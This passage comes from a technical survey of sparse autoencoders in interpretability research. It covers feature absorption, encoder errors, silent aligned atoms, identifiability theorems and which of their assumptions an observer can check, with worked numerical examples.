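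In its account, absorption arises step by step because each atom changes the residual left for the next. Suppose u alone already covers the joint activations. The remaining residual comes from inputs with the parent alone and points along v₁. The next atom learns that direction, but activating it when the child is present would not reduce the residual. A different first atom would leave a different residual, which is the paper's explanation for why SAEs with different random seeds can learn different dictionaries.

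The two kinds of recovery coincide under single-feature event dominance, which roughly means that inputs with one active feature outweigh inputs with several. Suppose we change the example so that the parent alone, the child alone and the two together are equally common. The features are then no longer nested, and atom u is a poor choice because v₁ and u can't reconstruct v₂ when it occurs alone. At λ = 0.1, the best two atoms lie about 2.5° from v₁ and v₂, each tilted slightly towards the other, and each can be active exactly when its feature is. In the nested version, the child never occurred alone, so no input required its atom to stay near v₂.

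Another such condition is that the directions form a regular simplex, meaning they are all equally far apart, like three directions at 120° in a plane. If two of those three features are active at strength 1, an encoder whose rows equal the atoms computes inner products of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and ReLU leaves only the correct two active. This can fail when the strengths are unequal. At strengths 3 and 1, the weaker feature's inner product is −0.5, so ReLU sets it to zero and the encoder misses that feature.

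An observer would have trouble checking the first condition, because measuring how often features occur alone requires knowing when they are active, which is what is in doubt.

The paper adds a limit that comes from the encoder. A single ReLU unit can activate an atom correctly only if some weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a bias, is positive on exactly the inputs where the atom should be active. Sometimes no choice of weights and bias achieves this. Suppose a parent feature with direction v₁ has two children with opposite directions, v₂ and −v₂, that never occur together. Reaching the lowest loss requires atoms along v₁, v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, with the first active only when the parent occurs alone. But v₁ is midway between v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, so the first unit's sum at v₁ is the average of its sums at those two points. If the sum is positive at v₁, it must also be positive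 when at least one of the children is present. In this case the encoder's limit prevents complete absorption, but it also prevents the code that the objective favours.

### Errors that the encoder adds

A better encoder would not prevent absorption. With atoms v₁ and u, the only code that reconstructs v₁ + v₂ exactly is (0, √2), so even a perfect solver would leave the parent's atom inactive. The encoder can make further errors. The difference between the codes it returns and the best sparse codes for the same atoms is called the amortisation gap.

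In the nested example with a negligible penalty, the gap is zero on the activations that occur in training, but not on a new activation in which the child appears alone. That activation is v₂, and the encoder returns (0, √2), which reconstructs v₁ + v₂. This wrongly includes the parent and gives a squared error of 1. The best code for these atoms is (0, 0.71), with an error of 0.5. This code also has the wrong support if one reads u as parent plus child, but its activation of u is half as large.

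O'Neill and colleagues gave a geometric argument that an SAE's encoder can't avoid this gap. The numbers that enter the nonlinearity are a linear function of the activation, so they span no more dimensions than the activation has, however many atoms the SAE has. The true codes span more dimensions, and a nonlinearity that acts on each number separately can't restore the missing ones.

They also trained the encoder without the decoder to predict the true codes of synthetic data. Networks with a hidden layer consistently predicted the codes better than the SAE's encoder did, and wider hidden layers did better still. Since every network was trained on the true codes, the shortfall comes from the encoder's architecture rather than from the reconstruction objective.

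Solving for each code separately after training, which O'Neill and colleagues call inference-time optimisation, can reduce the gap. It may change which atoms are active on every input without changing any of the cosines.

### Aligned atoms that never fire

Mohamed Abdessalem Bal's July 2026 audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tests how often trained SAEs recover a feature's direction but not when the feature is active. Its toy model compresses 32 input features into 8 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Each feature is zero 95% of the time and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The training loss gives later features less weight, and the model learned to represent 22 features and dropped the other 10.

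Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on the 8-dimensional activations. With k = 4, all 22 features had an atom with an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 in all three seeds, but with k = 13 only 11% did on average. Just over one feature is active at a time on average, so k = 13 allows far more active atoms than the data need. For the audit, Bal chose one SAE with k = 4 as a good example and one with k = 13 as a degraded example.

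For each feature, Bal presented 500 inputs in which only that feature was active and recorded how often its best-matching atom was active. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 atoms (77%) were never active. In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 (9%) were never active, and both had cosines above 0.9999.

The 77% is a share of all 22 best matches in the degraded SAE, most of which were poor. The abstract incorrectly presents it as a share of the features that pass the 0.9 threshold. Of the 17 features that make up the 77%, Bal names only one that passed, with a cosine of 0.92. The 9% does refer to aligned features, since all 22 passed in the good SAE.

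Bal then retrained both SAEs with a fully deterministic procedure. The good one again had 2 silent atoms among 22 aligned features. In the degraded one, 18 features now passed and 3 of their atoms (17%) were silent, with cosines of 0.986, 0.994 and 0.9995. The jump from 11% to 82% (18 of 22) is much larger than the variation between seeds in the first experiment, and Bal's only explanation is that the new procedure arrived at different weights. We can therefore infer little about other SAEs from the degraded SAE's rates. Both runs did, however, produce near-perfect matches that were never active.

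All five silent matches in the second run come from antipodal pairs, which are features that the toy model stored in almost exactly opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine of −0.9998. One atom was the best match for both because the score ignores signs. The atom was active on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, since an activation that points away from the atom gives a negative product, which ReLU sets to zero. Better training makes the match with feature 8 closer without making the atom any more active on inputs with that feature.

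A signed cosine would have rejected all five matches. Bal concludes that the SAE learned one atom for each shared line, but the test checked only the atom with the highest absolute cosine for each feature. Another atom could point along feature 8 with a slightly lower absolute cosine and be active whenever feature 8 is, and the test would miss it.

Bal instead attributes most of the 17 silent atoms in the first run to competition for the k slots in the code, which a correctly placed atom may lose on every input. The best evidence is a feature in the degraded SAE with a cosine of 0.924 and no antipodal partner. Its atom was active or silent depending on whether the same program ran on Linux or Windows. The two systems round differently in the last digit, which could decide whether an atom right at the cutoff is selected. The evidence for the other atoms is weaker, because a coefficient of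 zero could mean either that the atom lost the competition or that its product was negative to begin with.

The silent atoms were still useful for changing the model's output. Bal forced each one on, with its sign reversed to suit its feature, and divided the change in that feature's output by the average change in the others. The ratios were 310 and 203 for the two silent atoms in the good SAE. Switching the same atoms off while their features were present had no effect, since they were already off. Alignment was enough for steering, which uses only the decoder, but it was no help with monitoring, because that depends on the encoder.

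Among active atoms, those with a higher cosine tended to have a more specific effect when Bal switched them off. The correlation between cosine and the logarithm of that specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one. Cosine was therefore a poorer guide in the degraded SAE, where a researcher would most need one, but the difference is uncertain because the figures come from one seed and about 20 atoms per SAE.

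Presenting features one at a time also hides absorption. In the nested example, the parent's atom is active every time the parent appears alone, so it would score perfectly on this test despite a recall of 0.5 on the real mixture of inputs. Bal's toy features occur independently, so they could not reveal absorption. Bal notes that interactions between active features were not tested here or in a later trial on GPT-2 small.

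### Scoring both at once

Peng and colleagues scored direction and activity separately in a larger set of simulations with realistic mixtures of active features. Their synthetic activations have 512 dimensions and exactly 8 active features each. One dataset has 4,096 features with no hierarchy. The other has 1,024 families, each with a parent and two children, and each input contains four parents with one child apiece. Some features are far more common than others. Peng and colleagues trained 468 TopK SAEs on these data, with dictionaries ranging from 128 atoms to one atom per feature and k from 1 to 32.

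A feature's direction counted as recovered if an atom's absolute cosine with it was at least 0.9. To test activity, a cutoff for each atom and a one-to-one pairing of atoms with features were chosen on 200,000 inputs. A feature's activity counted as recovered if its paired atom then reached an F1 of at least 0.8 on 400,000 new inputs. Testing on new inputs matters because, with thousands of atoms and a free cutoff for each, some would fit a rare feature by luck.

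For child features, they changed the direction test. A child's direction can shift along its parent's, so they removed the parent's component from both the child and the atom before taking the cosine. This is a sensible correction for the shifts described earlier, but it prevents the direction test from detecting absorption. In the nested example, it turns u into v₂ and raises the child's cosine from 0.71 to 1. Parent and child would then both get perfect direction scores, while the parent's F1 remained 0.67. Only the separate activity test would reveal that half of the parent's inputs are missed.

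The SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees. They did best when k was close to the true number of active features, even if not equal to it.

Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes, counting an atom as persistent if every larger SAE had a match for it at 0.8 or above. They measured matches separately by the cosine between atoms (direction) and by the correlation between coefficients (activity). On the data with families, with k = 8, between 92% and 99% of atoms persisted by activity at every size. By direction, only 61.5% persisted in the smallest SAE, rising to 91.8% in one with 2,048 atoms. In small SAEs, then, when atoms were active was much more stable than where they pointed. Setting k far too low reduced persistence by activity the most, and atoms that kept their directions from one SAE to the next became active on different inputs.

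## What activations alone can determine

Peng and colleagues could score both kinds of recovery because they built the features themselves. Someone studying a real model has to infer the features from the activations, and different sets of features can produce the same activations.

### Two stories for the same activations

In the nested example, the only activations are zero, v₁ (the parent alone) and v₁ + v₂ (parent and child together), with the last two equally common. Another network could produce the same activations from two features that never occur together, one along v₁ with a coefficient of 1 and one along u = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 with a coefficient of √2. We call the first explanation of the activations the nested story and the second the exclusive story.

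Training favours the SAE with atoms v₁ and u. In the nested story this SAE shows absorption, but in the exclusive story it has a cosine and an F1 of 1 for both features. An SAE with atoms v₁ and v₂ is perfect in the nested story, but in the exclusive story its atom v₁ is active on both features' inputs, giving an F1 of 0.67, and no atom lies within 45° of u.

Collecting more activations cannot distinguish the parent-child account from the exclusive one, because both imply the same activations in the same proportions. Reading the inputs may not distinguish them either. If the parent is "starts with S" and the child is "is the word *short*", then the exclusive account has one feature for *short* and another for all other words that start with S. The second feature takes longer to describe, but a network's features need not have short descriptions.

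The general argument has four steps:

1. A certificate is a test computed from the activations and the SAE.
2. Two sets of features can generate identical activations.
3. An SAE can recover one of these sets and not the other.
4. The test gives the same result in both cases, so if the SAE passes, the test is wrong in one of them.

A test that is never wrong must therefore fail this SAE even when the SAE is exactly right.

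Any finite collection of activations has a rival explanation in which every distinct direction is its own feature and only one feature is active at a time. This explanation fits the data exactly, and none could be sparser. If it is true, an ordinary SAE, whose atoms are each active on many different activations, recovers the activity of none of the features. A certificate that such an SAE can pass must therefore rest on an assumption that rules out this explanation, such as a limit on the number of features.

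*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

If the parent's and child's strengths vary independently, their joint activations fill a region of the plane. This rules out the exclusive story, because a single feature along u can only produce activations on its own line. But as the previous section showed, the child's direction may still tilt away from the parent's by any amount without changing when either feature is active.

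### One dictionary, two encoders

The two stories above differ in their directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that the codes can be undetermined even when the directions are fixed. The paper constructs a dictionary for which every continuous encoder that activates at most k atoms can be replaced by a second encoder. The second encoder uses the same atoms, also activates at most k of them and keeps the reconstruction error within the same bound, but it activates different atoms on some inputs.

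The smallest case has k = 2 and four atoms in a plane:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447), (0.447, 0.894)

The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms, each with coefficient 1, and also of the last two, each with coefficient 0.745. Both codes are exact, have two active atoms and use only positive coefficients. For larger k, the two supports share another k − 2 perpendicular atoms, and all remaining atoms lie in the subspace that the first k span. Either group of k atoms spans this subspace, so an encoder can express any reconstruction with one group or the other.

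Suppose the four atoms are exactly the four true features, so every feature has a cosine of 1. If (1, 1) came from the first two features, one encoder has the support right and the other has it entirely wrong. The two SAEs have the same decoder, so decoder alignment, like any other score computed from the atoms, is the same for both. Reconstruction error does not distinguish them either.

The theorem does not establish how often this happens in practice. Its dictionary is artificial because all the atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so data that it reconstructs well would not need a sparse code. The rival encoder can be any continuous function and may use negative coefficients. For the activation (1, 0), the last two atoms need coefficients of 1.49 and −0.75, and a ReLU layer could not output the negative one.

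In one of Nelson and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, retrained SAEs had an average matched cosine of 0.94, but their sets of active atoms overlapped by only 49%. Using a better solver with the same atoms raised the overlap to 91%, so most of the disagreement came from weak encoders rather than from atoms that allow several codes.

### One feature, two distant atoms

A different construction needs only ordinary encoders. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models in which a few unusually large entries dominate the activations. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. To see what an SAE might do with this component, they isolate it and consider activations x = av, where v is a fixed unit vector. We take a to be positive.

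An SAE could use one atom along v with a coefficient of a. It could also take a direction w perpendicular to v, choose an angle θ, and use the atoms

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ w and d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ w

with a coefficient of a/(2 cos θ) each. The parts along w cancel and the sum is exactly av. A single layer can compute this code, because both encoder rows are simply v/(2 cos θ).

Another SAE can do the same with a different perpendicular direction. The cosine between any atom of one SAE and any atom of the other is cos²θ. At θ = 80° this is 0.03, so the two SAEs' atoms are nearly perpendicular even though both SAEs are exact and their atoms are active on the same inputs. The proof requires at least three dimensions and k of at least 2. There are infinitely many such SAEs, since θ can take any value between 0° and 90°.

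If v is a feature, its decoder alignment in either SAE is only cos 80° = 0.17, but each atom predicts when v is active with an F1 of 1. So neither a low nor a high cosine shows whether an SAE has recovered when a feature is active.

An L1 penalty disfavours the two-atom code, whose coefficients at 80° add up to 5.8a, compared with a for the aligned atom. TopK does not penalise this difference. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, agreement between seeds on the 50 most important atoms rose from 6% to 95%. But the same kind of penalty favours the absorbing pair in the nested example. A penalty selects one of several decompositions that fit the activations, and whether it selects the correct one depends on the network.

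Real SAEs show signs of this cancellation. Delisle and Tan took the atoms most aligned with the dominant direction and measured their contributions perpendicular to it. They divided the sum of the squared lengths of the separate contributions by the squared length of the combined contribution. Random sets of atoms gave a ratio of about 1. The aligned atoms gave 1.9 in Google's Gemma-2-9B and 457 in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, so in Qwen these perpendicular contributions almost entirely cancel.

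An observer can compute this ratio, and a large value is a reason not to interpret those atoms one at a time. Removing them one at a time can also mislead. In the construction at 80°, deleting one of the two atoms leaves a squared error of 8.3a², while deleting both leaves an error of only a².

### When a sparse code is unique

Nelson and colleagues' four atoms allow two codes because any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent. Classical sparse coding excludes such cases with a condition on the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark exceeds 2k, every code with at most k nonzero coefficients is unique for that dictionary. If two different codes of this kind gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero coefficients and would decode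 to zero. Some set of at most 2k atoms would then be linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition on the spark.

The three atoms in the first section's worked example have a spark of 3, which guarantees a unique code only for k = 1. The activation (2.4, 0.8) has the code (3, 1, 0), but it also has the code (1.8, 0, −1). In that example, only the ban on negative coefficients excluded the second code.

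Computing the spark is NP-hard, so researchers use coherence to bound it. Suppose that p atoms are dependent, meaning that some combination of them adds up to zero. Take the atom with the largest coefficient. The other p − 1 atoms must cancel it, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so (p − 1)μ is at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and k-sparse codes are unique whenever

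μ < 1/(2k − 1)

This is the certificate from the first section, rearranged. It requires a coherence below 0.2 for k = 3 and below 0.013 for k = 40.

The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on language-model activations have 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with k = 40. In any dictionary of this size, some pair of atoms has an absolute cosine of at least 0.033, so none can pass the coherence test at k = 40. The test would certify the best possible arrangement only up to k = 15, and random atoms, whose coherence is about 0.19, only up to k = 3. Yet random atoms in 768 dimensions almost surely have a spark of 769, which makes exact codes unique up to k = 384. A dictionary can therefore fail the coherence test even when its exact codes are unique.

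Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE with a certificate of its own. Each atom has only d nonzero entries, in positions fixed before training. For any set of atoms, the expansion deficit ε measures how far their entries collide: it is 0 if no two atoms share a position and approaches 1 if they nearly all do. The flatness β is √d times the largest entry in any atom, and equals 1 when all the nonzero entries have the same size. Every k-sparse code is unique if

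2β²ε < 1

for all sets of up to 2k atoms. A stricter condition, β²ε(2k + 1) < 1 for sets of up to k + 1 atoms, guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that adds one atom at a time, finds the correct support.

Mendoza-Smith computed both left-hand sides for SAEs with 4,096 atoms trained on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. Both were well above 1 in every setting. Counting entries helps explain this. With k = 64 and d = 50, a set of 128 atoms has 6,400 nonzero entries but only 512 positions for them. The deficit is therefore at least 0.92, and the first left-hand side is at least 1.84 whatever the SAE learns. With d = 7, the 64 atoms active on a typical input have a deficit of 0.36, which puts the second above 46.

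If the value is above 1, the theorem does not apply, but the codes may still be unambiguous. Orthogonal matching pursuit reduced reconstruction error on these SAEs by 15% to 25% compared with the encoder. But the theorems also assume exact reconstruction, and at d = 7 and k = 64 the solver's error was still 45% of the activation's length.

These certificates all take the atoms as given, so an SAE with the wrong atoms can pass. On the nested data, two SAEs pass, but at most one has the true dictionary. The SAE with atoms v₁ and u activates one atom at a time, and its coherence of 0.71 is below the limit of 1 for k = 1. The SAE with atoms v₁ and v₂ activates up to two at a time, and its coherence of 0 is below the limit of 1/3 for k = 2.

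*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* reports, citing a 2025 result, that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error must have a spark above 2k, which would make its features unique. Zero error on the data is not enough for this. Delisle and Tan's SAE for both signs of a has zero error and exactly two active atoms, but its spark is 2 because it contains an atom and its opposite. The conclusion does follow if the encoder recovers every possible k-sparse code from its decoded output, including codes that never occur in the data. An observer can test this on random codes, but not on all of them.

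### When the dictionary is unique as well

A theorem needs assumptions about the data to show that the dictionary is unique. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) assumes that the true dictionary has a spark above 2k and that the data contain enough different k-sparse combinations. Under these assumptions, any dictionary of the same size that can code each data point with k atoms must match the true one, except for the order and scale of its atoms.

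For suitably random data, (k + 1)/β points per possible support are enough, where β is the allowed probability of failure. With 16 features, three of them active, there are 560 supports, so 44,800 points suffice for 95% confidence. With 4,096 features, 40 of them active, there are about 10⁹⁶ supports. Fewer points may well be enough, but this proof can't show that. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves a version for noisy data, where the directions and codes are unique up to an error that depends on the noise.

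*Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) describes conditions that do not involve probability, such as every subspace spanned by k atoms containing at least k + 1 data points in general position. According to the paper, a non-degeneracy condition in this literature "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start".

Peng and colleagues go further by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features with non-negative coefficients, and that any 2K feature directions are far from linearly dependent. They also assume the features are rich, meaning that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains them all.

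Under these assumptions, no dictionary of the same kind can reconstruct the activations with fewer than K active atoms. A dictionary with fewer atoms than the true one must sometimes activate at least 2K of them. A dictionary with the same number of atoms and the same K must match the true one, except possibly in the order of its atoms.

The exclusive story has one active feature where the nested story has two, so richness would rule it out. But nested features are not rich, because the child never occurs without the parent and their strengths have a fixed ratio. No finite sample is rich either when K is at least 2, since finitely many points lie on finitely many lines. No amount of data can therefore rule out the story with one feature per activation.

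Their recovery theorem covers a more realistic case, in which the SAE has fewer atoms than there are features and reconstructs the activations only approximately. It assumes that:

- exactly K features are active on each input, and the SAE also uses K atoms;
- whenever one feature is present, any other feature is absent at least a fixed fraction of the time;
- the strengths of the active features vary over their whole range, with a density bounded above and below;
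- the SAE's loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.

The SAE then recovers the direction and activity of every sufficiently common feature. A feature is common enough if its frequency is at least a constant C times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, where m is now the number of atoms. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows like √m, so doubling that number requires four times as many atoms. The theorem doesn't give a value for C, so an observer can't use it to determine which atoms to trust.

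The proof matches subspaces first and single directions second. Suppose that K = 2. Activations with features 1 and 2 fill part of one plane, and activations with features 1 and 3 fill part of another. To rebuild both planes two atoms at a time, the SAE needs a pair of atoms that spans each plane. (It could use different pairs for different points in the same plane, and most of the work in the proof goes into finding a large enough region that uses only one.)

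The two planes meet along the line of feature 1. If the two pairs shared no atom, four atoms would lie in the three-dimensional space that the planes span, which would make them linearly dependent. The conditions on the dictionary rule this out, so the pairs must share an atom. Since that atom lies in both planes, it points along feature 1.

The second step fails for a child feature because every support that contains the child also contains its parent, so intersecting the subspaces never isolates the child's line. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' result for nested features, which guarantees recovery of their activity but not their direction.

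Nelson and colleagues' positive theorem also intersects the spans of supports, but it compares two SAEs with each other. It assumes that both meet these conditions:

- for any two inputs, the atoms active on either one are close enough to perpendicular that ‖Dz‖² is between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every code z on those atoms, with δ below 1;
- each atom is the only one shared by some pair of supports that occur, and any two atoms also occur in supports with nothing in common;
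- codes with the same support vary in every direction;
- activations are bounded, and each code is the best least-squares fit on its support;
- the reconstruction error never exceeds a small limit ε.

The SAEs then have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, and the differences vanish as ε goes to zero. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the researchers found that their original condition on how codes vary was too weak, and they replaced it.

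Trained SAEs have much larger errors than the theorem allows. For k = 40 and activations of length one, the theorem requires ε to be below 0.007, even if the active atoms are perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues' most accurate SAE on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.148, the square root of which gives a typical error of 0.38.

The proof does not depend on the second SAE having been trained. If there are as many true features as atoms, one could therefore replace that SAE with the true features and coefficients and obtain a recovery theorem. The observer would then have to know that the true features also meet the conditions. Nelson and colleagues make no such claim, and say that an SAE whose atoms pass their test has not been shown to recover the ground truth.

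### What training provably finds

Even if the data determine the features, training still has to find them. Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method can do this when the true directions are random Gaussian vectors and each data point is the sum of s features, drawn uniformly at random with equal strength. The biases keep each atom active on a target fraction p of the data. If p is in the right range and there are enough atoms, then with high probability training produces an atom for every feature, and the cosine similarity between the two approaches 1 as the problem grows.

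"Enough atoms" means at least n/pˢ for n features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For s = 3 the theorem also needs p to be no larger than about n^(−2/3), so the SAE needs around n³ atoms, or a billion for 1,000 features. With a million atoms per feature, an observer could know that some atom is aligned with each feature and still not know which one. In practice the method needs far fewer atoms. In one experiment, 8,192 atoms recovered all 128 features. The theorem's conclusion also covers only the features' directions.

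*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that when features are so rare that they almost always occur alone, an SAE's loss is near-optimal if and only if the SAE exactly rebuilds each feature when only that feature is active. An atom along the feature achieves this, but so do two atoms, one 80° to each side of it, so an SAE can reach the lowest loss without recovering the features.

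### Which assumptions an observer can check

| Assumption | Result that uses it | What the observer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's atoms have low coherence | Uniqueness of codes | Test |
| Atoms active on pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular | Nelson and colleagues | Test, on the inputs collected |
| The reconstruction error is small on every input | Nelson and colleagues | Test, on the inputs collected |
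| The SAE's dictionary has a spark above 2k | Uniqueness of codes | Partly test: low coherence confirms it, and a small dependent set refutes it |
| Some pair of supports shares only a given atom | Nelson and colleagues | Partly test: finding a pair confirms it, but failing to find one proves nothing |
| The loss is close to the lowest possible | Peng and colleagues | Partly test: a much better SAE refutes it |
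| Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions | Every recovery theorem above | Take on trust |
| The true directions are far from dependent | Peng and colleagues | Take on trust |
| No feature always accompanies another | Peng and colleagues | Take on trust, except for labelled features |
| Directions are random and strengths equal | Chen and colleagues | Take on trust |

An observer can test the assumptions about the SAE but not those about the features. Every theorem with a conclusion about the true features needs at least one assumption that the observer cannot test.

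One testable condition is that the atoms active on two similar inputs are nearly perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues approximate this set with the 80 atoms that have the largest encoder outputs on a single input. They compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between these atoms, then average the squared deviations from 1. The result would be 0 for perpendicular atoms and about 0.10 for random ones. A standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, so its atoms that are active together overlap more than random atoms do. An SAE that allows negative coefficients and was trained with a penalty on this score reached 0.11. However, the theorem requires a limit on the largest deviation over all pairs of inputs, which an average over a sample doesn't provide.

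Results about other kinds of training have the same gap. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that a classifier's activations can determine the hidden variables behind its labels, even though the observer sees neither those variables nor the matrix that compresses them. The proof requires that the variables are k-sparse, the matrix has a spark above 2k, and the classifier has reached its lowest possible loss.

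*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, as the data grow, SAEs trained on part of the data and SAEs trained on all of it converge to the same features. One of its four conditions is that all SAEs with the lowest possible loss have the same features, up to order. Retraining could turn up a counterexample, but no number of runs with matching features can prove the condition. Even if the condition holds, all the optimal SAEs in the nested example could have the same wrong pair.

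### What one known direction adds

Suppose the observer learns the exact direction of one feature, such as v₁ in the nested example. This rules out neither story, because v₁ is a feature in both. The SAE with atoms v₁ and u also matches it with a cosine of 1 in both. In the exclusive story, that atom is active exactly when the feature is, but in the nested story it is inactive whenever the child is present, even though the feature is active then. Because the activations, the SAE, the known direction and the cosine are the same in both stories, no test based on these alone can certify that the atom is active when the feature is.

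Learning v₂ instead rules out the exclusive story, which has no feature along v₂. But in a third story, there are features along v₁, v₂ and u, and the activation v₁ + v₂ sometimes comes from v₁ and v₂ together and sometimes from u alone. The child is then present on some inputs and absent on others with exactly the same activation, so no encoder could detect it correctly on all of them, however good the atoms are.

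A known direction becomes more useful once the observer assumes something about the other features. Measuring a noiseless activation x along a feature's direction v gives

x · v = z + interference

where z is the feature's own coefficient and the interference comes from the other active features. If none of these has an absolute cosine above μ with v, and their coefficients add up to at most Z, then the interference is between −μZ and μZ. Any input with x · v above μZ must contain the feature. With μ = 0.1 and Z = 20, for example, a measurement above 2 is proof that the feature is present.

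A lower measurement proves much less. In the first section's worked example, feature 2 was active at strength 1, but the activation's dot product with the feature's direction was −0.8. The observer can measure x · v on any input, but both μ and Z depend on features whose directions and coefficients the observer does not know.

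## What an observer can check with a chosen subspace

An observer can more easily check how much of a feature lies outside a chosen subspace U of the activation space than whether an atom points along the feature, though the conclusion is weaker. If the unit vector v is the feature's direction and Qv is the part of v perpendicular to U, then ‖Qv‖² is the share of v's squared length that lies outside U. It is 0 if U contains the feature and 1 if the feature is perpendicular to U.

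Applying the same split to an activation x gives a residual Qx, which the observer can compute without knowing any features. Under assumptions discussed below, the variance of these residuals sets an upper limit on ‖Qv‖², even for features nobody has identified. We call this limit a residual-direction cap.

### Choosing the subspace

One choice for U is the span of the leading principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. No other subspace of the same dimension leaves less variance outside. But a high percentage of variance inside U doesn't show that U contains most of the features. When a single direction accounts for most of the variance, as in the models that Delisle and Tan studied, a one-dimensional U could capture that variance and still leave out nearly every feature. It is more useful to compare the variance outside U with the variance of one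 feature.

U can also be the span of a few atoms, such as those that respond to month names. An observer can then check whether those atoms together cover a feature. The group has to be small because all of an SAE's atoms together usually span the whole space, so no feature could lie outside it. The SAEs that Plascencia trained would pass this test if all their atoms were included, although none of them recovered the dictionary.

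An observer who has a list of known features can use their span as the subspace, and the residual is then whatever the list doesn't account for. A subspace can also be learned. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* trains a low-rank linear map alongside the SAE to reconstruct the part of each activation that has no sparse description. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a rank-24 map reduced the number of atoms active on a large share of inputs by up to 84%.

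The fewer dimensions U has, the more informative it is that a feature lies inside it. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has 99% of its squared length outside a 24-dimensional subspace, but only 13% outside a 2,000-dimensional one. An observer who fits U to a sample of activations should also measure the variance outside U on new activations, because that variance will be lower on the sample used for fitting.

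### Deriving the cap

Let ε² be the total variance of the residuals, meaning their average squared distance from their mean. Suppose activations are sums of features plus independent noise, and no two coefficients are correlated. Then

ε² = Var(z₁)‖Qv₁‖² + … + Var(zₘ)‖Qvₘ‖² + (noise variance outside U)

No term is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For every feature i,

‖Qvᵢ‖² ≤ ε² / Var(zᵢ)

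For example, let ε² be 0.02 and let each feature have a coefficient of 1.5 when active. A feature active on a fraction p of inputs then has variance 2.25p(1 − p). In Plascencia's synthetic data, p was 1/32 for ordinary features and 1/1,024 for nested children, with strengths between 1 and 2.

If the feature is active on 1 input in 32, its variance is 0.068 and the cap is 0.29, so the feature lies within 33° of U. At 1 input in 1,024, the variance is 0.0022 and the cap is 9.1, which rules nothing out because the squared length can't exceed 1. The cap is informative only if the feature is active on more than about 1 input in 110.

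The observer can tighten the cap by replacing ε² with the largest variance of the activations along any single direction outside U. Let u be the unit vector along Qvᵢ. The variance along u is at least Var(zᵢ)‖Qvᵢ‖². The observer doesn't know u, but u lies outside U, so the variance along it can't exceed the largest variance, which the observer can compute. If U is spanned by the leading k principal components, the largest variance is that of component k + 1.

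| Feature active on | Cap from a total variance of 0.02 | Sharper cap if 100 directions share the 0.02 equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1 input in 32 | 0.29 | 0.003 |
| 1 input in 100 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 1 input in 1,024 | 9.1 | 0.091 |

The improvement is large when many directions share the leftover variance. If one direction holds all of it, the two versions agree.

Neither version is much use when superposition fills the whole space. Suppose m equally variable features cover d dimensions evenly. The variance in every direction is then m/d times that of one coefficient, so the sharper cap is m/d for any U that omits at least one dimension, which is above 1 when there are more features than dimensions. The check requires a subspace that holds nearly all the variance, and the activations may not have one.

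### When features fire together

Independent noise adds to ε², which makes the cap looser but still correct. Noise that depends on the features can cancel part of their contribution, which is a bigger problem. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, reports that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of an SAE's error vector, so an observer can't safely assume that whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct is independent noise.

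Correlated coefficients can break the cap outright. Take two features

v₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6)

and let U be the horizontal axis. Each feature has a squared length of 0.36 outside U. If the two are always active together at equal strength, their vertical parts cancel and every activation lies exactly in U. The variance outside is zero, and the cap wrongly places both features inside U.

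The formula's cap can be too low even when the two coefficients are only partly correlated. If both have variance s² and their correlation is ρ, the variance outside U is 0.72s²(1 − ρ), so the formula gives a cap of 0.72(1 − ρ). This cap is below the true value of 0.36 whenever ρ exceeds 0.5.

A lower bound on how independently the coefficients vary repairs the argument. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is at least κ, which means that every weighted sum of coefficients whose squared weights add up to 1 has a variance of at least κ. Then

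ε² ≥ κ(‖Qv₁‖² + … + ‖Qvₘ‖²)

and each squared length is at most ε²/κ. In the example κ is s²(1 − ρ), so the two squared lengths add up to at most 0.72, which is exactly their true total.

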